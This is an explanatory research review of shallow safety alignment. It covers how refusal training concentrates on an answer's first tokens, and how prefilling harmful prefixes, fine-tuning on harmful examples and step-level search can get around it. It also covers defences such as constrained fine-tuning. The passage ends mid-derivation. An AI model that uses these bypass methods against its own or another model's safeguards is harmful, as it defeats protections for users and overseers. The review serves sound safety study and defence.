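# Shallow safety alignment and search that branches from partial answers

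## Next-token prediction, refusal and step-by-step search

A language model has shallow safety alignment when its safety training has changed mainly the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answers. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a model with shallow alignment does refuse them, usually with a stock apology. Further into an answer, its probabilities for the next token stay close to those of the same model before any safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) named this property and traced several known weaknesses of chat models to it.

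Many systems now write an answer in steps, comparing several possible continuations at each step and keeping the best before going on. They therefore do much of their writing from the middle of an answer, where shallow safety training has barely changed the model's behavior.

### How a model writes an answer

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The part of the answer already on the page is the prefix, and the probabilities for each new token depend on the request and on the whole prefix. Write $x$ for the request, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix before it. The probability of an answer of $T$ tokens is then a product:

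$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the three tokens of an answer have conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36. If the first two tokens are already in place, the chance of completing the answer is 0.8, because only the last token still has to be generated. The model continues from the prefix it is given, however unlikely it was to produce that prefix itself.

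*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several rules for picking the token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random.

The formula gives the same next-token probabilities for the same prefix, whoever wrote it. A sampled prefix is generated by the model itself, while an imposed prefix comes from another source, such as a user or another program. The two differ in how often the model would produce them unaided, and it would almost never produce some imposed prefixes.

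### What training adjusts

Pretraining produces a base model by raising the probability of each actual next token across an enormous body of text. A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator and fragments of web page text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

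Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of that further training. Developers collect good answers to sample requests, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers, given the tokens before it. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Lambert calls this a per-token update.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a score. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training shifts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

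$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised model it started from. The second term charges a price, set by $\beta$, for drifting away from that starting point. Without it the model can wander into text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

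Direct preference optimization, or DPO, pursues the same objective with fewer parts. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Let $m(y)=\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$. For each pair, with $y_w$ the answer people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, DPO minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

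where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. By the product formula, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. A model can therefore lower this loss by changing many tokens a little or a few tokens a lot, and the loss itself does not specify which.

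Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a stage in current practice. In this stage, a checker replaces human preference, for example by checking a mathematical answer. Below, "aligned model" means a model trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, by any mix of these methods.

### Refusal and prefilling

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use the term "hard refusal" for the plainest kind, in which the model apologizes, says it cannot help and offers nothing else. The wording varies little. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that a Gemma model of similar size opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

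Those models are old, and training practice has since changed. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI, starting with GPT-5, replaced the choice between complying and refusing with an approach called safe-completions. During reinforcement learning, the final answer gets one score between 0 and 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is their product. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer that stays within the policy can get a substantial one. A model trained this way may begin a safe answer with something other than an apology, so its first few words are less useful for predicting the rest.

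Prefilling means placing text at the start of the model's answer so that the model continues it. It is the simplest way to impose a prefix, and it began as a convenience for programmers. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier documentation page, one example asks Claude for its favorite color and supplies the start of an answer that says green and stops at "because". Another supplies a single opening brace, which makes the model produce structured data without a preamble. Programmers also used prefilling to resume interrupted answers and, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, to avoid unnecessary refusals.

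Prefilling can also start a model on a harmful answer, so safety researchers use it as a test. Anthropic has withdrawn the feature from its newer models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to the release notes in its *Claude Platform* (2026). The company says better instruction following has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can still prefill any text, because they control what the model continues.

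### Two measurements

Per-token KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures, at one position in an answer, how far the aligned model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's. With $P$ for the aligned model's probabilities and $Q$ for the base model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, "Sorry" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15. Ten tokens later the choice is between "the" and "a". The aligned model gives 0.55 and 0.45, the base model gives 0.5 each, and the divergence is about 0.005. Identical probabilities would give exactly zero. In this invented case, training has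 changed the opening over two hundred times as much as the later position.

Measuring divergence at any position requires a prefix, so the researcher has to choose a text, which may be one the aligned model would hardly ever write. A low divergence deep inside a harmful answer shows how the model behaves if it gets there, but not how often it does.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attacked model gives a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues compute it over their 330 instructions, with GPT-4 judging harm, and call the same share a harmfulness rate when there is no attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that rates from different studies often measure different things because the studies use different requests, judges and rules for combining repeated attempts. For example, if a request draws one harmful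 answer in a hundred tries, the attack succeeds under a rule that counts any harmful answer among the hundred, but would usually fail if only a single try counted. Rates from the same study under the same rule are much safer to compare.

### Search as proposing and scoring

Search methods for language models combine a proposer, the language model that generates candidates, with a scoring function that rates them. The search keeps the candidates with the highest ratings. The scoring function can be a trained reward model, a program that runs code against its tests, or the proposer itself when asked to judge its own work. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, distinguish this use of reward from its use in training. In RLHF, reward permanently changes the model's parameters, whereas in search it guides work on a single problem without changing them.

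A number puzzle called the Game of 24 shows where the methods differ. The player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution takes three steps:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

In best-of-N sampling, the proposer writes N complete solutions, each starting from the question alone, and the scoring function picks one. All the branching happens before the first token. If the task is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution that opens with 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, but the proposer still writes it out to the end.

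Beam search scores partial answers. Its classic form keeps the few most probable token sequences at each position, while the version for reasoning extends answers a whole step at a time and ranks them by the scoring function. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, describe a common arrangement in which the search holds $k$ partial solutions, the proposer generates $k$ continuations of each, and the search keeps the best $k$ of the resulting $k^2$ candidates.

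Suppose $k$ is 2 and the surviving first steps are 13 − 9 = 4 and 10 − 4 = 6. After the first, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, the proposer might generate 10 − 4 = 6 or 4 + 4 = 8. After the second, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, it might generate 13 − 9 = 4 or 6 + 9 = 15. A good scoring function keeps the two candidates that leave 4 and 6. All four branches start after a finished equation, which is included in the prefix.

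Tree search also keeps the partial solutions it has passed over so that it can return to them. A depth-first version follows the most promising line until its score falls too low, then goes back to the previous step and tries another. Monte Carlo tree search extends partial solutions, adds the outcome to a running total for every step along the way, and uses these totals to choose where to branch next, with some allowance for steps it has rarely tried. Wei and colleagues note that in some systems each node of the tree is a complete answer and each branch is a rewrite of it. Step-level search, which matters most here, branches from partial answers instead.

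The best-known early example is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 both to propose the next equation and to rate each candidate as sure, maybe or impossible. Despite the name, the search it ran on this game was a step-level beam search. On 100 fairly hard games, a single chain of reasoning solved 4%, search that kept one partial solution per step solved 45%, and search that kept five solved 74%. Sampling 100 complete chains per game and counting the game as solved if any chain was right gave only 49%. About 60% of single chains had already failed at the first equation, so most of the computation spent on later equations was wasted. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the division into proposing and scoring is still used.

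The search and the scoring function contribute separately. Dalal and colleagues kept the model and the search fixed and changed only the scoring function. A search width of four raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, by 8.9 percentage points over a single sample per step when a reward model trained to judge individual steps provided the scores. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the model's own confidence was the score.

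Where a branch starts doesn't affect safety in a number puzzle, but it may when the request is harmful or when a harmless task passes through a harmful step. Under best-of-N, each candidate has to get through the opening tokens, where an aligned model is most likely to refuse. Under step-level search, the proposer writes an opening once for each first step, and every later candidate continues from one of those openings, so only the later factors of the product formula still apply. The prefix is sampled from the proposer, but the scoring function selects it, and selection can favor text that the model would seldom produce in a single attempt. If safety training acts mainly on an answer's opening, it is unclear what governs a branch that starts later.

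## What shallow safety training is and how it is measured

In shallow safety alignment, training changes little more than an answer's opening, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Qi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an extreme case. Take a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$, with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$. Suppose training pushes the probability of the first token down to 0 but leaves the remainder certain once that token is in place. The probability of the whole answer is then

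$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)=0\times 1=0$$

This model never writes the harmful answer unaided, so testing it only with harmful requests reveals no problem. If someone else supplies the answer's first token, the model completes the answer every time. Ordinary probability theory leaves probabilities conditional on an impossible event undefined, but a language model computes next-token probabilities for any text it receives, even text it would never write.

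Real models give every token some probability, so shallowness is a matter of degree. Suppose a base model has a 0.6 probability of starting a certain harmful answer and a 0.8 probability of finishing it once started, so it gives the full answer with probability 0.48. Shallow training might cut the probability of starting to 0.001 and leave the probability of finishing at 0.8, for a total of 0.0008. Deeper training might cut the probability of starting only to 0.08 but the probability of finishing to 0.01, which also gives 0.0008. The two models are equally likely to give the full answer from the prompt alone, but after a harmful start the shallow one finishes it 80 times as often. Qi and colleagues call alignment deep when the chance of finishing stays low even with much of the harmful answer already in place.

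Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the definition into two conditions on the aligned model's next-token probabilities after $t$ tokens. Before some position $t_1$, they lie close to those of the safety training data. Beyond some later position $t_2$, they lie close to the base model's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{aligned}}\big]<\varepsilon_1\ \ (t<t_1),\qquad \big\|p_{\text{aligned}}-p_{\text{base}}\big\|<\varepsilon_2\ \ (t>t_2)$$

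Neither position has a fixed value, so the definition does not specify how many tokens count as a few. It also compares the aligned model with its base model rather than with a standard of harm. The second condition is harmless in the middle of a refusal, because a base model given half a refusal usually continues it. In the middle of a harmful answer, the condition means that the aligned model continues as the base model would, so the danger depends on the base model.

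### Giving a base model the first words of a refusal

To test the effect of the aligned models' stock refusals, Qi and colleagues began answers from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the first few words of those refusals and let the models continue. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
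|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the base models were nearly as safe by this measure as the aligned ones, which gave no harmful answers after any of these openings. A change to a handful of tokens could therefore account for most of the difference in safety. The experiment shows that such a shortcut exists, but not whether the developers' training used it.

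In the table, the base Llama model still produced a harmful answer in 16.4% of cases after "I cannot", while the aligned model never did, so the effect of training must extend slightly beyond the second word. The scoring may also make the base models look safer than they are, because their answers often stray from the task, and a rambling, unhelpful answer does not score a 5.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a newer model, using a method that transfers alignment by mixing models' next-token scores during generation. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.5% of 520 harmful requests without the method, 92.7% at a depth setting of 3 and 97.3% at a setting of 20. But the count relied on matching refusal phrases, so it favors the kind of opening that such a method would promote.

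### Where the probabilities changed

Per-token KL divergence tests more directly whether training took the shortcut. Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to compute it on, but the aligned models would hardly ever write any. They instead had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning, answer all 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence on those answers was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

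The most important limit on this result is that GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful prefixes, rather than either model in the comparison. The prefixes that the aligned model would occasionally write itself may differ in style and content, and the model may continue them differently.

The imposed text also weakens one way of describing the finding. Qi and colleagues write that the models spend most of their KL "budget" on the first few tokens. The divergence between two models over whole answers does split into a sum over positions:

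$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The average on the right is over prefixes sampled from the aligned model $P$. Values measured on another model's answers do not add up to this total, so they show where the two models differ along a particular text, not how training distributed the total across token positions.

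An earlier study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), compared aligned models with their base models on 1,000 mostly ordinary requests. The aligned models answered by always choosing the most probable token, and the study checked how the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The models diverged less as the answers went on. The tokens that training had shifted most were largely stylistic, such as greetings and transitions, along with words of apology and warning.

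Lin's team used text the aligned model itself produces, though mostly in answer to harmless requests, while Qi's team used harmful text from elsewhere. The decline appears in both studies, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-3.5's writing, and it may have little to do with safety. A long prefix narrows what can sensibly come next, and two models that both assign a high probability to the same word can't differ much. Lyu and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign a much higher probability to the actual next token after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers.

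Predictable text cannot fully explain the low divergence deep in the GPT-3.5 answers, because later training to recover from harmful starts raised it in those same answers. But as Qi and colleagues point out, a high divergence shows only that two models differ. They may differ in safety or tone, or one may have changed for the worse. Determining whether a model is safe at a given position requires checking how it actually continues from there.

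### Starting the model on a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues therefore gave the aligned models the first $k$ tokens of the same GPT-3.5 answers and let them write the rest. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate rose from 0% with no prefix to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10 and 57.0% with 40, then fell to about 48% with 80 and 160.

Most of the rise comes within five tokens, which fits the view that safety training protects the opening of a response and little after it. A model with deep alignment would have stayed near zero throughout. This experiment is the strongest of the study's four kinds of evidence because the researchers changed only the prefix and observed what the model then did.

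Llama-2-7B-Chat is also some way from the extreme case, since 43% of its answers did not count as harmful even with forty harmful tokens in place. In some of those answers the model may have returned to a refusal, and others may be continuations too vague or incompetent to earn the top score. The attack success rate does not distinguish these cases. A model could also give harmful answers 57% of the time after an imposed start and still do so very rarely in ordinary use.

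The study also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat without prefilling its answers. The researchers sampled many answers to each request under varied sampling settings and kept the most harmful one. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 54.9% of the requests. This figure isn't comparable with the prefilling rates because it counts the worst of many tries. Still, it means that the model can sometimes write a harmful prefix itself instead of refusing.

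Qi and colleagues do not claim that shallow alignment explains every weakness. An attack that presented requests as code succeeded against the same model in 82.5% of cases, and it still succeeded in 53.5% after the recovery training that made prefilling largely ineffective.

### Undoing safety by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on their own examples, can quickly undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the share of harmful answers on the test set rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (single updates of the model's parameters), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

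The researchers also measured the effect of this training at each token position. The loss and the gradient, which measures how strongly a token affects the parameter update, were both highest on the first few tokens of the harmful answers. The fine-tuned model's probabilities also differed most from the original's at these positions, as measured on answers the fine-tuned model wrote.

The high loss on the first tokens of a harmful answer would appear at any depth of alignment. A model that opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal gives a harmful opening very little probability, and improbable tokens have a high loss. The comparatively low loss on later tokens points to shallow alignment, because a deeply aligned model should have a high loss there too.

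If safety rests on the opening, protecting the opening should preserve it. To test this, Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with

$$-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model as it was before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. Each token starts with its usual influence on training. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was in the original model, its influence shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Suppose a token has become ten times as probable. With $\beta_t=0.1$ it keeps about 89% of its influence, and with $\beta_t=2$ it keeps about 2%.

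The main experiment set the constraint to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens. The table compares the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with those for versions that used the same constraint at every position. The last column shows whether the model could still learn, based on a separate, harmless fine-tuning run on school mathematics.

| Constraint during fine-tuning | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples | Mathematics accuracy after harmless training |
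|---|---|---|
| None (standard fine-tuning) | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 34.8% |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Mainly the first five tokens | 4.6% | 37.4% |

Constraining mainly the first five tokens kept the model almost as safe as it had been and only slightly reduced its ability to learn. The strongest evidence is the comparison with the run that used 0.1 at every position, which differed only in the first five positions but had a rate of harmful answers more than 80 percentage points higher. The same constraint also lowered the rate under two other fine-tuning attacks, from 79.5% to 8.1% and from 90.9% to 10.9%. On Gemma, the rate under the attack with harmful examples was 1.9%, compared with 81.6% under standard fine-tuning.

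A moderate constraint on every token did nearly as well against the harmful examples but clearly worse against the other two attacks. The 4.6% depended on raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without this, 29.1% of answers were harmful, because the constraint has no effect at the very start of training and the first large updates can break the refusals before the constraint starts to work. The gradual start did not help on its own against the harmful examples, as 89.4% of answers were still harmful under standard fine-tuning.

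The experiment does not show that the later parts of the constrained model's answers stayed safe. The model may have learned the harmful continuations while keeping its habit of not starting them. The method also protects a model only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to apply it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do so, but an attacker with a copy of the weights has no reason to.

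Fine-tuning on harmless data caused some of the same damage. Ten steps of training on conversation summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 22.1%, and the final rate was 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the summaries start directly, without the cheerful preamble the model had learned to produce. Training would then make large changes to how the model opens its answers, which would disturb its refusals too. This is still a hypothesis, but the early rise in harmful answers supports it.

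### Related claims about alignment

Shallow safety alignment is easy to confuse with other claims about how superficial or concentrated alignment is. The best known is the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. The hypothesis concerns how much alignment training adds, whereas shallow safety alignment concerns which part of an answer the training changes.

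The difference is clearest in the precise version of the hypothesis that Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) give in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how long a program must be to make a pretrained model perform a task well, and found that 151 kilobytes is enough for strong performance on some tasks. A change that small could affect every token of an answer, while a change thousands of times larger could affect only the opening.

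Qi and colleagues think their results support the hypothesis, but either claim could be true without the other. A model might gain substantial new abilities after pretraining and still rely on its first few words to refuse. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the part of alignment that is only restyling by changing just the last step, where the model chooses each token. Restyling made up a large part of alignment, particularly for safety, but tasks that require reasoning and context depended on more than restyling.

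A related claim concerns the training data. For *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; the first author is a different Qi) cut off the ends of the preferred and rejected answers in preference datasets and trained reward models on the shortened answers. One reward model matched the preferred choice in 75.85% of test cases when trained on full answers, 76.35% when trained on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. Early text therefore carries most of the information about which answer people prefer, across many subjects. But 40% of a long answer can be hundreds of tokens, far more than the few involved in shallow safety alignment. The result also describes where the information lies in the data, which may differ from where training changes a model's probabilities.

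A third line of work looks for the parts of the network responsible for refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews studies that traced safety behavior to 50 attention heads (units that pass information between tokens), to 5% of neurons and even to a single neuron. Depth in this work usually refers to layers, the successive stages of computation that produce each token. How widely safety is spread across the network does not determine how far into an answer it lasts, since a few components could enforce it at every position and a network-wide mechanism could act only at the opening.

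Their own experiments show that this kind of concentration depends on the training method. They trained three base models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse, and compared three types of training data: plain example answers, examples with written reasoning, and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In two of the models, the internal signal for refusal rose gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, but peaked in the middle layers after the other two methods. The attacks altered the request and did not supply any of the answer, so the experiments did not measure how many tokens into the answer each model's safety extends.

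### What 2026 work finds on newer models

Results from Llama 2 (2023) and the first Gemma (early 2024) may not hold even for their own successors. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 21.3% for the first generation of Gemma and 19.0% for the second. The rate was between 32.9% and 35.2% in every run on the third generation, and between 7.5% and 14.8% in every run on the fourth. These attacks did not use prefilling, and the models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, but the results show that the rate did not steadily rise or fall across generations.

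Newer training methods can produce a different pattern of divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training that works through a model's written reasoning. The trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout answers on safety data and low on general data. The general data provide a control that the Llama and Gemma measurements lacked, and show that the divergence later in answers is specific to safety topics. This divergence may still reflect a new style of reasoning about safety as much as safer behavior.

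*ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model assess a conversation before it commits to an answer. The aligned model differs from an unaligned version of the same design throughout the assessment, most of all near the token that records the decision, and the difference then fades. Both versions differ from the base model from the first token onward because the base model starts answering at once, without an assessment first. A divergence curve therefore depends on the choice of reference model, and high divergence late in an answer can come from a change of format.

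Imposed prefixes still work against many current models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than twenty prefilling strategies and found that such attacks work consistently against all major current open-weight models, although some reasoning models resist the generic ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that imposed prefixes multiplied attack success rates by 3.4 on average across the models tested.

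Other results are much lower. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), one prefilling test succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of cases on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 1% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, before the study's own training. Another method in the same comparison succeeded against the Qwen3 models more than 55% of the time, so they were not hard to attack in general. The contrast with the larger prefilling study suggests that success depends heavily on the prefix, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence about the others.

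These attack rates do not measure shallow alignment as defined above, because they do not compare the aligned model with its base model. A model can continue a harmful prefix even if training has greatly changed its probabilities for later tokens, because the change may still be too small or of the wrong kind to prevent this. For current models, there is much more published evidence that imposed prefixes work than that the probabilities for later tokens still match the base model's.

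## Why training leaves later tokens close to the base model

Safety training usually covers whole answers, yet its effect fades after the first few tokens. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) argues that training has nothing to correct in later tokens if an answer's opening already determines whether the answer will be harmful. Lyu and colleagues argue that training on the later tokens of refusals changes little because a base model already continues a refusal confidently once one has begun.

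The explanations suggest different remedies. Young concludes that developers need a different training objective, while Lyu and colleagues keep an ordinary loss and change the partial answers the model trains from.

### How harm enters the gradient

Young studies training that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})$$

where $\text{Harm}(y)$ scores a complete answer from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts. This is the RLHF objective with harm in place of reward and the base model as the reference. The request stays fixed, so the formulas leave it out.

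The conditional expected harm $h_t$ is the average harm score of the finished answer when the model continues from the first $t$ tokens. Token $t$ changes this average by $\Delta_t=h_t-h_{t-1}$. The change averages to zero over the tokens the model might sample, because $h_{t-1}$ is the average of $h_t$ over those tokens.

The harm information at a position is the average squared change, $I_t=\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$. Its sum over all positions is the variance of the harm score across the model's answers. The harm horizon is the last position with any harm information, so the tokens up to that point fully determine the score.

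The gradient of expected harm shows how a small change to the model's parameters would affect it. Young derives the contribution of each position as follows:

1. Since $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\ln P$, the gradient of expected harm is $\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)\,\nabla\ln P(y)]$.
2. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so $\nabla\ln P(y)=\sum_t s_t$. Here $s_t=\nabla\ln P(y_t\mid y_{<t})$ is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more probable. For any prefix, $s_t$ averages zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities must always add up to 1.
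3. The harm score equals its overall average plus all the changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_T$. Multiply this sum by $s_t$ and take the average. The overall average and the changes before position $t$ drop out, because the prefix fixes them and $s_t$ averages zero. The changes after position $t$ drop out because they average zero themselves. Only $\Delta_t s_t$ remains.
4. Because $s_t$ averages zero, the average of $\Delta_t s_t$ is a covariance. Replacing $\Delta_t$ with $h_t$ leaves it the same, since $h_{t-1}$ is constant for a given prefix.

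The result is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(h_t,\,s_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

A position therefore contributes only if the choice of token there affects expected harm. Past the harm horizon, $h_t$ is the same for every next token, so its covariance with anything is zero. Before the horizon, a position's contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, provided the sensitivity of the next-token probabilities to the parameters is bounded.

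Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality", and that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to those objectives. The gradient formula is sound, but this conclusion depends on the early tokens determining whether a response is harmful.

The harm information in later tokens is usually small rather than zero. A language model gives every token some probability, so a horizon at the fifth token would require a harm score that ignores everything after that token. An answer that begins to comply and then refuses would have to score as badly as one that complies in full. But in the prefilling results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, many answers that begin with forty harmful tokens still do not count as harmful.

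### A two-token example

Suppose an answer has two tokens. The model complies at the first token with probability 0.1 and otherwise refuses, which makes the answer harmless whatever the second token is. If it complies, it switches to refusing at the second token with probability 0.3, which also makes the answer harmless. Otherwise it completes a harmful answer with a score of 1.

Expected harm starts at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. It falls to 0 if the answer begins with a refusal and rises to 0.7 if it begins with compliance. Harm information at the first token is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7² = 0.0441. The second token affects expected harm only in the 10% of answers that begin with compliance, so its harm information is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021.

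If the probability of complying drops to 0.001 and the probability of turning back stays at 0.3, harm information at the second token falls to 0.00021. An answer that starts by complying still has a 70% chance of ending in harm, so its outcome is as uncertain as before. The signal is a hundred times weaker only because the model starts by complying a hundred times less often.

The gradient also shrinks. The last two rows of the table show how fast expected harm changes as training raises the log-odds of each choice, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

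| | Complies with probability 0.1 | Complies with probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm information, first token | 0.0441 | 0.00049 |
| Harm information, second token | 0.021 | 0.00021 |
| Effect of raising the log-odds of complying | +0.063 | +0.0007 |
| Effect of raising the log-odds of turning back | −0.021 | −0.00021 |

The training signal at the first token shrinks almost as fast, so rare visits to later tokens don't alone explain why training would favor the opening. The order of training matters more. If training starts from the original probabilities, follows the exact gradient of expected harm, and adjusts both log-odds together, the probability of turning back rises from 0.3 to about 0.86 by the time the probability of complying falls to 0.001.

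Suppose instead that supervised fine-tuning on refusals comes first, which is closer to common practice. Its examples contain no harmful starts, so it could cut the probability of complying to 0.001 while leaving the probability of turning back after a harmful start near 0.3. Reinforcement learning would then begin with almost no signal at either token.

Sampling makes the problem worse because reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from a limited number of answers. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample 16 answers to each request and discard requests on which every answer does well, since there is nothing to compare. In the example, a group of 16 contains at least one harmful answer 69% of the time when the model complies with probability 0.1, but only 1.1% when it complies with probability 0.001.

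### Is the optimal solution shallow?

A weak gradient slows learning but doesn't determine where it would end. The KL penalty is also an average over the model's own answers, so when compliance becomes rare, the benefit of changing the second token and the penalty for changing it shrink together.

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) gives the exact solution for each next token. In the notation used here, it is

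$$\pi^*(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})\;e^{\lambda V^*(x,\,y_{\le t+1})}$$

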